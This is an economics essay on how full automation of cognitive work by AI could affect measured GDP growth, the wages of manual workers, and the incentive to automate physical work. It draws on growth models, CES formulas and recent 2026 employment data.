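Valuing current output at old prices can produce absurd totals. In a comment on the economist Philip Trammell's forum post *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Jess Riedel takes a transistor's price in 1949 as about $1,000 and present production as nearly 10²¹ a year. At the 1949 price, transistors alone would be worth about 10²⁴ dollars a year, some ten billion times the actual world economy, but nobody would have bought that many at $1,000 each.

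Theorists sometimes avoid the problem by measuring everything in units of one product, but the result then depends on which product they choose. According to *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2019), American growth since the Second World War averages 1.03 percentage points a year more in units of investment goods than by the official method, and 0.27 points less in units of consumption goods. Growth measured in investment goods also shows no long-run slowdown. A growth rate from a model of AI may therefore not be comparable with the official rate reported in the news.

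### Can people gain a lot while growth slows?

Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, accepts that growth may stagnate in this way but denies that we can learn much from this about how far the economy has changed. Coey's example is a version of Baumol's two-sector model in which houses are the stagnant product and code is the progressive one. Coey compares code to lighting, which became enormously cheaper without adding much to measured GDP. Coey thinks the useful question is how many industries AI will change in the same way.

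This is partly right, because a growth rate near zero describes how fast people are gaining now, while their standard of living also depends on everything they gained before. If σ were 0.9 in the table's economy, growth would take about 46 years to fall below 1 percent a year, and by then people would be 37 times as well off as at the start. At σ = 0.5, growth falls below 1 percent in the sixth year, when people are only 1.5 times as well off. In Coey's simplest case, people use houses and code in a fixed ratio and end up with twice as much of each, which is a large gain but well short of "incredible abundance".

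In the CES example, the index captures everything people gain. According to Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, this requires that everyone have the same tastes and that people keep dividing their spending in the same proportions as they grow richer, if prices don't change. Economists call such tastes homothetic. A product's price then reflects what one more unit is worth to its buyers, its share of spending reflects what 1 percent more of it is worth, and adding up these small gains gives the whole gain. In year 4 people have 16 times as much cognitive output, and they are exactly as well off as if they had 47 percent more of everything. Coey concedes in a footnote that accumulated growth tracks living standards under this condition.

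The same dispute came up in the discussion of John Wentworth's 2021 LessWrong essay, *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. Wentworth argued that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised, so even a huge jump in AI could leave the curve smooth. One commenter replied that this weighting is correct, because a transistor that helped to plan a flight to the moon in 1960 was more valuable than one that helps somebody watch a video in 2021. If extra units of a cheap product remained very valuable, people would keep spending on it and it would keep its weight in GDP. Wentworth answered that his argument had never relied on GDP as a measure of consumer value. A smooth curve still can't show that technology is advancing smoothly, which is what matters to anyone using GDP to predict how abruptly AI will arrive.

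Coey's case is stronger where the CES assumptions fail. A large productivity gap gives firms a reason to invent substitutes for whatever remains expensive, so σ may rise. The formula also includes only two products and leaves out quality improvements and new products.

### New and better products

Quality improvements are easier to account for than new products. BEA mostly relies on price indexes that compare the same model of a product in both periods, or that estimate statistically what buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory. These methods do not catch every improvement. New products are harder because they have no earlier price. If a drug that patients would have paid $10,000 for first goes on sale at $100, GDP includes only the $100. The GDP-B project tries to fill part of this gap by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up various new products,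 especially free software. Trammell thinks that perfect surveys of this kind would solve the problem if everyone had identical, homothetic tastes.

An invention can make people better off and still leave real GDP lower than it would have been. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, imagine an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5 percent a year, until someone invents the string quartet, whose productivity grows at 1 percent. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so spending gradually shifts to quartets and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. People are better off with the music, but real GDP eventually ends up far below what it would have been without it. Trammell adds that if the quartets later disappear, people have exactly as much food as they would have had anyway, but the GDP index stays lower because it grew more slowly while the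 quartets existed.

Trammell's 2025 post applies this to AI with an example in which full automation raises productivity by 30 percent a year and makes a new product possible. After 14 years, people buy about 66 units of the new product for each unit of the old one, at equal prices. Progress on the new product then stops, while output of the old one begins to double every year. Because the old product has one sixty-seventh of spending, real GDP grows by 1.5 percent a year, less than the 2 percent before automation. Without the new product, GDP would double every year, but everyone would be worse off.

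Riedel objected that this is still Baumol's effect, because the same slowdown occurs if the second product was always available but people did not want it until they had enough of the first. The arithmetic does seem to be the same, but in the usual cost disease some existing work is hard to automate, while in Trammell's example machines can make everything that people made before and growth is still slow. A low GDP figure would therefore not show that physical work had remained a bottleneck.

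Chain-weighting can also overstate progress, so it has no general bias towards understating it. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021) examines American total factor productivity, which rose by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014 and would have risen by 78 percent if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947. But if spending shifted towards slow-growing industries entirely because people became richer or changed their tastes, the gain by the standards of today's consumers was only 47 percent. An older and richer population wants more health care, and it values the cheaper manufactured goods of the 1950s less than buyers did at the time. If prices caused part of the shift, the figure should lie between 47 and 60 percent.

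### Measuring wellbeing without GDP

One alternative, built by Jones and Peter Klenow, combines consumption with leisure, life expectancy and inequality. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* describes their estimate that France reaches about 92 percent of the American level on this measure, though its income per person is only about two-thirds as high. The measure is a clear improvement for comparing countries in one year, but over long periods it has the same difficulty with quartets because it still includes real consumption.

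Trammell and Jones avoid real consumption altogether by looking at what people will pay to stay alive. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives the arithmetic: if workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, they put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $10 million. This value depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much they would enjoy spending the money instead:

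VSL = lifetime utility / utility of one more dollar

Nobody can observe the utility of a dollar, but interest rates give a clue to how it changes. Someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and still saves at 5 percent must expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4 percent less to them each year. Writing ρ for the discount rate and i for the interest rate,

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

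In Trammell and Jones's American data for 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grows by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars, the nominal interest rate i averages 4.7 percent, and the discount rate ρ is set at 1 percent. Lifetime utility therefore grows by 2.3 percent a year (6.0 − 4.7 + 1), or about sevenfold over the period. It grows about fivefold with a second estimate of the VSL, and doubles in the conventional calculation from consumption. Because the method needs no price index, it can in principle capture new medicines, better products, cleaner air and political freedom.

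But the results are fragile. If the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the baseline, all of the increase comes before 1980. From then until 2024, lifetime utility falls by 0.5 percent a year, or about a fifth in total, during the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The figures for 1980 and 2024 come from different methods, and Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubted that much could be learned by joining them, so the decline may not mean that life got worse. People may also pay more for safety because fewer of them believe in heaven or because they are more aware of the risks. The method gives a reason to suspect that GDP misses large gains, but not yet a usable estimate of their size.

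Cruder measures may be enough for other purposes. Trammell suggests using energy consumption to gauge how quickly an economy depletes natural resources. Binder, a researcher who argues that explosive growth remains possible, counts physical output instead of GDP.

### A larger share without more output

Shares of spending, like growth rates, need careful interpretation. In the table's economy, physical work goes from 66 to 97 percent of spending in four years, even though the number of pipes repaired and patients bathed stays the same. The whole increase comes from the price of physical output, which more than doubles relative to prices in general.

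A sector's share of spending can also rise while its output rises. In the economy of musicians and car workers, the share spent on performances rose from one-fifth to four-fifths while the number of performances quadrupled, because workers had moved into music. American firms, by contrast, use far more computing than they did in 2000, but computing earns a smaller share of their income.

BEA advises against correcting for this by calculating shares of real output. At year-0 prices, cognitive output would make up 89 percent of the economy in year 4, even though people spend only 3 percent of their money on it that year. Measuring productivity in money can also mislead. In *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease*, service workers produce no more than before, but they look more productive because the price of their output rises.

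Statisticians can separate price from quantity only if they can define a unit of physical work. This is easy for bricklaying, where they can count bricks, but harder for nursing. If AI helps a nurse notice an infection a day earlier, the patient gets better care in the same hour, and a price index that misses the improvement will show only that nursing has become more expensive.

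## What happens to the wages of manual workers

In Baumol's economy, musicians' pay rises because orchestras compete for workers with car factories, which keep hiring however productive they become. If AI does all cognitive work, a software company with no employees doesn't compete for workers, so its productivity gains don't raise plumbers' pay in this way. A plumber's pay then depends on how much buyers will pay for one more repaired pipe and how many former office workers have become plumbers.

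"Wages" can mean several things in this argument. A plumber's real wage is what their pay can buy, and their relative wage is their pay compared with what other workers earn. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to all workers, and it can fall while real wages rise.

### Newcomers and equipment

Jones and Tonetti's division of income into thirds, for cognitive labour, other labour and capital, is enough to show how far these measures can diverge. Suppose σ between the three is 0.5, all workers start on the same pay and AI makes cognitive output unlimited. If output and the number of manual workers both start at 1, then

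real manual wage, as a multiple of its starting level = (total output / manual workers)²

| | Total output | Real manual wage | Return on each unit of equipment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| AI does all cognitive work and nobody changes trade | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |
| All the displaced workers take up physical work | 2 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| They do so and the stock of equipment doubles | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

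If nobody changes occupation, manual workers' pay more than doubles, while the people who used to do cognitive work earn nothing. If all the former cognitive workers move into manual work, output doubles, but a day's manual wages buy exactly what they did before AI. In that case the owners of equipment collect the whole gain, because twice as many people need the same vans, tools and buildings.

More equipment restores the higher wage. But if the scarce third input is land, the outcome in the last row never occurs, because nobody can double the supply of city land.

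The result for the third row is sensitive to σ. The real wage would fall by 63 percent if σ were 0.3 and rise to 2.3 times its starting level if σ were 0.7. Here the same σ describes both how well cognitive output replaces physical output and how well workers replace equipment.

### Kording and Marinescu's model

Kording and Marinescu separate those two kinds of substitution. In their model, physical output P comes from equipment and from workers who have to be there in person. Cognitive output C comes from AI and from everyone else. With their baseline numbers,

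P = [0.7K^(−0.67) + 0.3L^(−0.67)]^(−1.5)

C = [a^0.45 · M^0.55 + (1 − a)^0.45 · (1 − L)^0.55]^1.72

Y = [0.2P^(−0.67) + 0.8C^(−0.67)]^(−1.5)

K is the stock of physical equipment (1.38), M is the amount of AI (9), L is the fraction of workers in physical jobs, and a is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. People move freely between the sectors until both pay the same wage.

The exponents in the first and third lines correspond to a σ of 0.6, which Kording and Marinescu take from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing and also use between the two sectors. They use 2.2 between AI and cognitive workers, based on estimates of how readily buyers swap one physical good for a similar one. They also assume that doubling every input to cognitive work yields slightly less than double the output, as in professional services. They chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.2 to make the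 wage rise and then fall, rather than taking them from studies like these. That pattern therefore illustrates a possibility and is not evidence that wages will follow it.

When AI takes over more tasks, two forces act on the wage:

% change in wage = (1/σ) × (% change in total output − % change in physical workforce)

The first term in the brackets is the scale effect. Cheap cognitive output makes the economy more productive, and physical workers share in the gain. The second is the reallocation effect, as former cognitive workers crowd into physical jobs and have to share the equipment there. (This simple version holds for small changes, and only because σ is the same inside the physical sector as between the sectors.)

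Solving the equations with the amount of AI held fixed gives the path below. The second row is the baseline, with output and the wage set to 100, because Kording and Marinescu suggest, as a rough starting point, that computers had already taken over about 14 percent of cognitive tasks by 2018.

| Cognitive tasks done by AI | Workers in physical jobs | Total output | Real wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
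| 0% | 18% | 32 | 76 | 86% |
| 14% | 47% | 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 127 | 102 | 29% |
| 70% | 81% | 167 | 96 | 21% |
| 90% | 93% | 181 | 88 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 187 | 82 | 16% |

Most of the rise in wages happens by the second row. After that, the wage rises another 2 percent and then falls by about a fifth, even though output nearly doubles. Over the same rows, the physical workforce more than doubles but has no more equipment than before.

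However, the size of the fall deserves little weight, because the second row poorly matches the American economy. It has 47 percent of workers in physical jobs, while Kording and Marinescu's own survey figure is 30 percent, and its labour share is far below the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues assume.

Whether wages rise or fall also depends on the chosen numbers. If the weight on physical output is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise all the way to full automation. If the two sectors are closer substitutes, output grows more but wages end up lower, because virtual products draw spending away from the things people still make. Doubling the amount of equipment would leave the final wage about 10 percent above the wage in the second row instead of 18 percent below it.

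The amount of AI matters even more. Adding AI to tasks it already does raises cognitive output without replacing anyone, whereas automating a new task replaces the people who did it. In a second set of simulations, AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years while its quantity doubles every six months. Wages then rise steadily and level off some time after the last cognitive job is gone. With the baseline numbers, they level off at 5.7 times the wage in the second row, and labour's share of income is about 35 percent.

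If AI doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. If AI doubles at that rate and the two sectors are substitutes with a σ of 1.33, wages fall for a while but can then grow without limit.

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that it seems better to assume the amount of it grows than that it stays fixed. The plateau still depends on displaced workers settling into physical jobs immediately and at no cost. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most theory compares an economy before and after a change and leaves out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between.

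In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in the cognitive sector falls, a condition that can be tested. Wages may not fall even then, because output may grow enough to make up for the crowding of workers into physical work. In the baseline version, wages are certain to fall if automation raises the physical workforce by a larger percentage than it raises cognitive output.

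### Licences and expertise

All workers in this model are identical and earn the same, so it can't show how pay might diverge between manual trades. Licensing is an obvious reason it might. Suppose half of the manual workers in the economy of thirds are in licensed trades, such as electrical work, which no newcomer can enter. All the displaced workers then go into unlicensed work, such as cleaning and warehouse work, where the number of workers triples.

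If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between all inputs is 0.5 and the stock of equipment stays the same, licensed workers earn 3.2 times what they did before AI, and unlicensed workers earn 0.36 times what they did. With free entry, both groups would earn the same as before AI. The barrier therefore raises licensed wages ninefold relative to unlicensed wages. It also reduces total output, which reaches 1.8 times its original level instead of the 2 times it would reach with free entry.

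AI may lower skill barriers by helping beginners with the difficult parts of a job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, and measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, while employment tended to fall because fewer people qualified for the work.

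Wages for accounting clerks and inventory clerks moved in opposite directions as parts of both jobs were automated. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them the harder problems. Their wages rose by 39 percent, while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Machines took over the inventory clerks' difficult tracking and pricing, leaving them the counting and stacking. Their wages fell by 13 percent, and their numbers grew by 175 percent.

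A plumber who uses AI only for invoices and scheduling still does the skilled part of the job, like the accounting clerk. But if a camera and an earpiece let a beginner find and fix the fault under instruction, plumbing could come to require less expertise and pay less, as happened to inventory clerks. Manual pay could therefore come under pressure long before robots can do the repairs. Licensing would delay this only where the law barred beginners from the work.

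### Construction jobs in 2026

The most visible recent gain for manual workers comes from building data centres. Goldman Sachs estimates that this work has added 319,000 American construction jobs since 2022 beyond the industry's wider trend, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). In November 2026, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings, a group that includes electricians, added 8,800 jobs while total American payrolls shrank by 6,000.

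Goldman's June estimate was 212,000 jobs, growing by about 9,000 a month, according to Barchart's *Billionaire Sam Altman Says OpenAI Was 'Pretty Wrong' About AI Jobs*. The increase since then has averaged roughly 20,000 a month, so either hiring has sped up a great deal or the bank has revised its figures.

These jobs are weak evidence for the models, in which manual workers gain because cognitive output has become cheap. Data-centre builders are in demand because AI companies are spending heavily on equipment, and they would be even if the equipment later proved useless. (Binder expects a similar surge of factory hiring if companies rush to build robots.) The demand for data-centre builders may also be short-lived. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects AI investment's lift to the economy to be largest around the start of 2027 and then shrink, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman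 Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026).

Goldman compares employment with a trend rather than counting hires at individual sites, so other projects that need the same trades, such as power lines or chip factories, could explain part of the gap between the two. Long-term interest rates have also risen by about one percentage point since early 2026. If that has held back housebuilding, it has lowered the trend for construction as a whole and made data-centre work look stronger by comparison.

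Job counts also don't measure pay. Contractors may have raised wages to attract electricians, or hired workers laid off by housebuilders. Nurses and home carers would make a useful comparison because they do physical work but don't build data centres. If electricians' pay rose much faster than carers' pay, the investment boom would be the more likely cause. A rise in both would fit the models better, though an ageing population could also push up carers' pay.

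Displaced office workers do not yet seem to be moving into physical jobs on a large scale. Goldman estimated earlier in 2026 that the replacement of workers by AI was reducing American payroll growth by about 25,000 jobs a month. At that rate, displacing a million people would take more than three years. Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed* describes the pressure as narrow but severe in places, with employment in American call centres 39 percent below trend.

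Young people may be the first to move into manual work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were below 1 percent. A graduate who can't find a first office job can train as an electrician more easily than a 50-year-old manager can, though the training takes time.

Kording and Marinescu doubt that their condition for falling wages has been met. They cite American research implying that physical occupations such as food preparation have lost employment share because firms that don't use AI have grown more slowly. An OECD survey, reported in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), loosely supports their doubt. It found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Economists would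 need the same figures by type of job to test the condition properly, since a firm can add warehouse staff while cutting clerks.

### When machines can do physical work too

Higher manual wages last only as long as physical work needs people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people earn once computers, and the machines they control, can do every job. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and maintaining roads are likely examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely.

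As computing becomes abundant, firms automate all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside the machines. They may also keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the long run,

wage = value of one unit of computing × units of computing needed to do the worker's job

Computing here includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires. If the resources needed to replace a carpenter could earn $60,000 a year elsewhere, the carpenter earns $60,000. Supplementary work that has not been automated pays below this level, because above it employers would switch to machines.

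The labour share still falls to zero. It cannot exceed the computing needed to replace everyone divided by the sum of that and all actual computing. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform 10²¹ operations a second and that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Computing capacity would therefore have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people, which is only about 16 doublings. After another seven doublings, labour's share could be no more than 1 percent.

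Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn more in total than they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But an individual worker's pay can still fall. Suppose machines can do everything in a plumber's job except work in cramped spaces. Plumbers then earn a premium because that task is scarce, and when a new robot can do it, their pay drops at once to the cost of replacing them. The drop is gradual only if computing is too scarce for firms to use the robot everywhere immediately.

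### Why wages might collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a much darker result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the tasks people can.) In their model, output combines many complementary tasks. Capital and people are interchangeable in the tasks that machines can do, and only people can do the rest. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

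capital / labour > automated tasks / remaining tasks

Once enough tasks are automated, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. Some go back to competing with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what one unit of capital earns. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, the starting level in Korinek and Suh's simulations, this happens once machines can do 82 percent of tasks. With their parameters, the wage falls 64 percent, from 1.40 units of output at the start to 0.50 after the collapse.

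The two papers differ because they assume different starting economies. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing, so they can withdraw from the AI economy and lose nothing. Korinek and Suh's workers already depend on machines for 61 percent of tasks. Full automation roughly triples the rent the machines' owners can get elsewhere, so workers who tried to carry on as before would have to pay that higher rent. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when people need other scarce resources, and today's builders and nurses need equipment, buildings and land.

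Whether wages collapse depends on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Suppose there are always some tasks left that machines can't do, and write x for the percentage of them that machines take over each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the stock of capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, and wages behave as follows:

| Remaining tasks automated each year (x) | Long-run growth of real wages |
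|---|---|
| Up to 9% | 2x |
| 9% to 18% | 2 × (18% − x) |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Automating 1 percent a year gives wage growth of 2 percent, close to past experience. Faster automation helps workers until the rate reaches 9 percent a year. Beyond that it hurts them, because capital can't grow fast enough to keep labour scarce.

One of the simulations resembles rapid cognitive automation that leaves physical work to people. Machines take over a large fraction of tasks within a few years, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again. A manual worker's wages could therefore fall and recover without the job itself being automated.

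Fixed resources such as land or minerals rule out a lasting recovery in wages. If a tenth of income goes to these resources, even slow automation eventually makes wages collapse. In that simulation, wages peak after about ten years because each addition to capital yields less and investment dwindles. But if AI also speeds up invention, wages can rise again after a collapse, since people become more productive along with the machines. Wages can also recover in Restrepo's model when he adds automated science, although labour's share of income still goes to zero.

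Workers' wages would fall at different times. Korinek and Suh rank people by the most computationally demanding task they can do, and those near the top keep high wages the longest. Moravec's paradox suggests that a roofer who balances on wet slates could rank above an accountant.

### Services that people want from people

Even perfect robots might leave some demand for human-intrinsic services such as concerts. Trammell examines whether these could sustain the labour share in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He begins with a case in which they do. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

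10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is everything that machines make and L is human services. This person could live well without any human services, which can never provide more than one-eleventh of the greatest possible satisfaction. But hold L at 1 and let K grow. Spending on human services is 9 percent of the total when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then the consumer is so well supplied with machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing.

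There is some evidence that labour is a luxury in this sense. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector" in which the human is part of what people buy, and adds that the desire for status and exclusivity would strengthen the shift.

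Trammell thinks that human-intrinsic services will slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. In Hubmer's data, the labour share fell over recent decades even though the country grew richer and capital goods became cheaper, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Trammell compares human services to Coca-Cola's original drink. Its share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Similarly, later generations of Mongolians bought cars and telephones, though a medieval economist might have predicted that once people had enough horses and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers.

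People's limited time is another constraint on demand for human services. Going to a concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment, and if that entertainment becomes good enough, some people would decline the concert even if it were free. Human services would also have to compete for spending with land, historical artefacts and other things that stay scarce.

The comparison with soda is suggestive, but it holds only if people are attached to other people in much the same way that they are attached to a brand. Trammell concedes that they may not be, since audiences prefer watching human chess players to watching stronger programs. However, the arts would be growing from a small base, since US wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

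A low labour share would not by itself make workers poor. Trammell expects real wages to rise in the simplest models of full automation, because people could specialise in whatever they do least badly compared with machines, though he thinks wages could also fall to zero. A high labour share might do little for most manual workers if a few famous performers earned most of it. A nurse or a childminder may be able to sell human company along with physical help, but a roofer probably can't, because the householder is paying for a roof that doesn't leak.

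## Why the reward for automating physical work grows

Homeowners who want a roof that doesn't leak will accept one built by a machine, so the more roofers charge, the more a machine that can do the work is worth. The cost disease therefore increases the incentive to automate such work, which would remove the slow productivity growth that causes the disease.

### What a 1 percent improvement is worth

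Economists can measure that incentive with a result Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem states that if one part of the economy becomes 1 percent more efficient, total output rises by 1 percent times that part's sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that nothing else about the economy changes this result, however complex its supply chains, as long as markets are perfectly competitive and the change is small. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10 percent less productive and output falls by 2 percent. The paper adds that the theorem describes the long run, after everyone has adjusted.

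An industry's sales can change a lot relative to GDP, and the economic effect of a disruption or improvement in that industry changes with them. World oil sales rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, as wars, embargoes and a revolution cut supply. Baqaee estimates that a disruption of a given size did four times as much damage in 1980 as it would have in 1972. By the same arithmetic, a better oil rig was also worth four times as much.

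Physical work could follow a similar path. The table uses the earlier example of an economy that earns $100, with $34 going to cognitive work and $66 to physical work. It shows what a 1 percent improvement in each is worth before and after cognitive output rises tenfold.

| | 1% more physical output | 1% more cognitive output |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $0.66 | $0.34 |
| After, σ = 0.5 | $1.37 | $0.07 |
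| After, σ = 1 | $1.44 | $0.74 |
| After, σ = 2 | $1.15 | $1.87 |

The value of improving physical work roughly doubles in all three cases. It rises even at σ = 2, where physical work's share of income falls, because the whole economy has grown. But inventors choose between projects, so they also compare this value with that of improving cognitive work, and the comparison depends heavily on σ. At the start, an improvement in physical work is worth about twice as much as an equal improvement in cognitive work. Afterwards it is worth nearly 20 times as much if σ is 0.5, and less than two-thirds as much if σ is 2.

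The theorem overstates the gain from large improvements because physical work's share shrinks as its output grows. With σ at 0.5, doubling physical output raises total output by 49 percent before the change in cognitive work and by 91 percent after it. Multiplying the 100 percent increase by physical work's share would give 66 and 95 percent.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses a version of the theorem to estimate the effect of AI from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each. A similar calculation for robots shows why the order of automation matters. Robots that cut the cost of a tenth of physical work by 30 percent would add about 2.0 percent to output at the start and, with σ = 0.5, about 2.9 percent once cognitive output has risen tenfold.

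### When a firm buys the robot

These gains go to the economy as a whole. A firm that buys a robot looks only at its own costs, and competition may force it to pass on most of the saving to customers, as American industries did in Nordhaus's data. It buys the robot if, over a year,

(interest rate + depreciation rate) × price + running costs < hourly labour cost × hours of human work replaced

A robot might cost $100,000, lose a fifth of its value each year and need $10,000 a year of electricity and repairs. If a firm borrows at 10 percent to buy it, the robot costs the firm $40,000 a year. If it replaces 1,600 hours of human work a year, it pays for itself wherever labour costs more than $25 an hour.

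Higher manual wages therefore bring adoption forward, possibly by many years. Industrial robot prices have fallen about 5 percent a year since 1995. If the whole cost of using a robot falls at that rate, a rise in the manual wage to 2.25 times its old level makes robots break even about 16 years earlier. An 18 percent fall in the wage, as in Kording and Marinescu's model with a fixed amount of AI, makes them break even about four years later.

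The reward to the economy for automating physical work can grow even when the reward to a firm for replacing each worker does not. In the economy where income is split into thirds, manual workers earn $33 of every $100 at the start. Once AI does all the cognitive work, their total pay is $75 if nobody changes occupation and $67 if all the displaced workers move into manual jobs. Either way, the wage bill that robots could replace roughly doubles. If nobody moves, each manual worker earns 2.25 times as much as before. If all the displaced workers move, each manual worker earns no more than before, so an employer has no more reason to replace any particular one.

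In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) thinks that robots will be so cheap that such differences hardly matter. A humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, so it should cost tens of thousands of dollars if produced in similar numbers. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night.

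The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, installation, the computing that controls the robot, and the people who step in when it gets stuck. It also assumes that the robot always has work to do. If it works only one eight-hour shift, five days a week, the payback takes 25 weeks. Finally, the calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, but *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robots' abilities for Epoch AI, found that robots typically took three to ten times as long.

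Suppose the robot works at a fifth of a person's speed for 20 hours a day and costs $3 an hour to run. It does $120 of human work a day at a running cost of $60 and pays for itself in about 16 months, so many businesses would still buy it. At $130,000, the price Rivière and Denain give for one company's humanoid, it would take about six years to pay for itself and might wear out first.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) makes a similar estimate for a more expensive robot. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour does $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers only the rent on existing factories. If everyone wanted robots at once, manufacturers would have to build new factories quickly, which Forethought estimates would lengthen the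 payback period to one or two years, though cheap AI labour in robot-making might shorten it to about one year. The first few buyers could therefore recover their money sooner than those who buy during a boom.

### Where the research goes

Most of the robots in these calculations do not exist yet, so the speed of automation also depends on what inventors choose to work on. In Acemoglu's (2002) framework of directed technical change, two forces pull research in opposite directions. The price effect draws it towards scarce inputs, because what they produce sells for more, while the market size effect draws it towards abundant inputs, because an invention can be used with more of them.

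The CES formula makes it easy to compare the two. When cognitive output grows relative to physical output, the reward for improving physical work, relative to the reward for improving cognitive work, changes by a factor of

(C/P)^(1/σ) × (P/C)

The first term is the price effect and the second is the market size effect. If cognitive output rises tenfold, the market for improvements to physical work shrinks to a tenth of its former size relative to the market for improvements to cognitive work. If σ is 0.5, the relative price of physical output rises a hundredfold, so the relative reward for improving physical work rises tenfold. If σ is 2, the price rises only about threefold and the relative reward falls by two-thirds. Research therefore shifts toward the scarcer kind of output when the two are complements (σ below 1) and toward the more abundant kind when they are substitutes (σ above 1).

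Research tends to reduce the relative price of physical work whether σ is below or above 1. *Economic Growth Lecture 12* (Acemoglu, 2009) states the general result that when an input becomes more abundant, the technology people develop in response raises its value relative to other inputs. Here the abundant input is cognition. If σ is below 1, inventors make physical work more productive, and the relative price of physical output falls. If σ is above 1, they find better uses for cognition, which buyers then prefer to physical work. Research may take decades to have this effect, and it may not fully reverse the original price rise.

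However, a shortage of workers encourages only some kinds of invention. The historian John Habakkuk argued that scarce labour spurred American technology in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that scarcity encourages technology that reduces what an extra worker adds to output and discourages technology that increases it. A robot that nails shingles is probably the first kind, and a better nail gun the second. Inventors therefore have more reason to build the robot if roofers stay scarce. If thousands of former accountants take up roofing, more people buy nail guns and roofers' wages are lower, which makes the robot less attractive.

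According to Epoch AI, the largest AI models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1 percent as much computing in training as the leading models in other fields. If automating physical work became more rewarding than automating other work, companies could raise that a hundredfold on computers as large as those they already use for language models. Whether this would improve robots depends on what is holding them back.

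### Can an AI that does remote work run a robot?

Binder argues that AI that can do cognitive work cheaply would itself supply most of the technology still needed to automate physical work. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and an AI system that could do all remote jobs would have to predict how objects move, reason about space, react in real time and learn as it worked. A system with those skills could also operate machinery.

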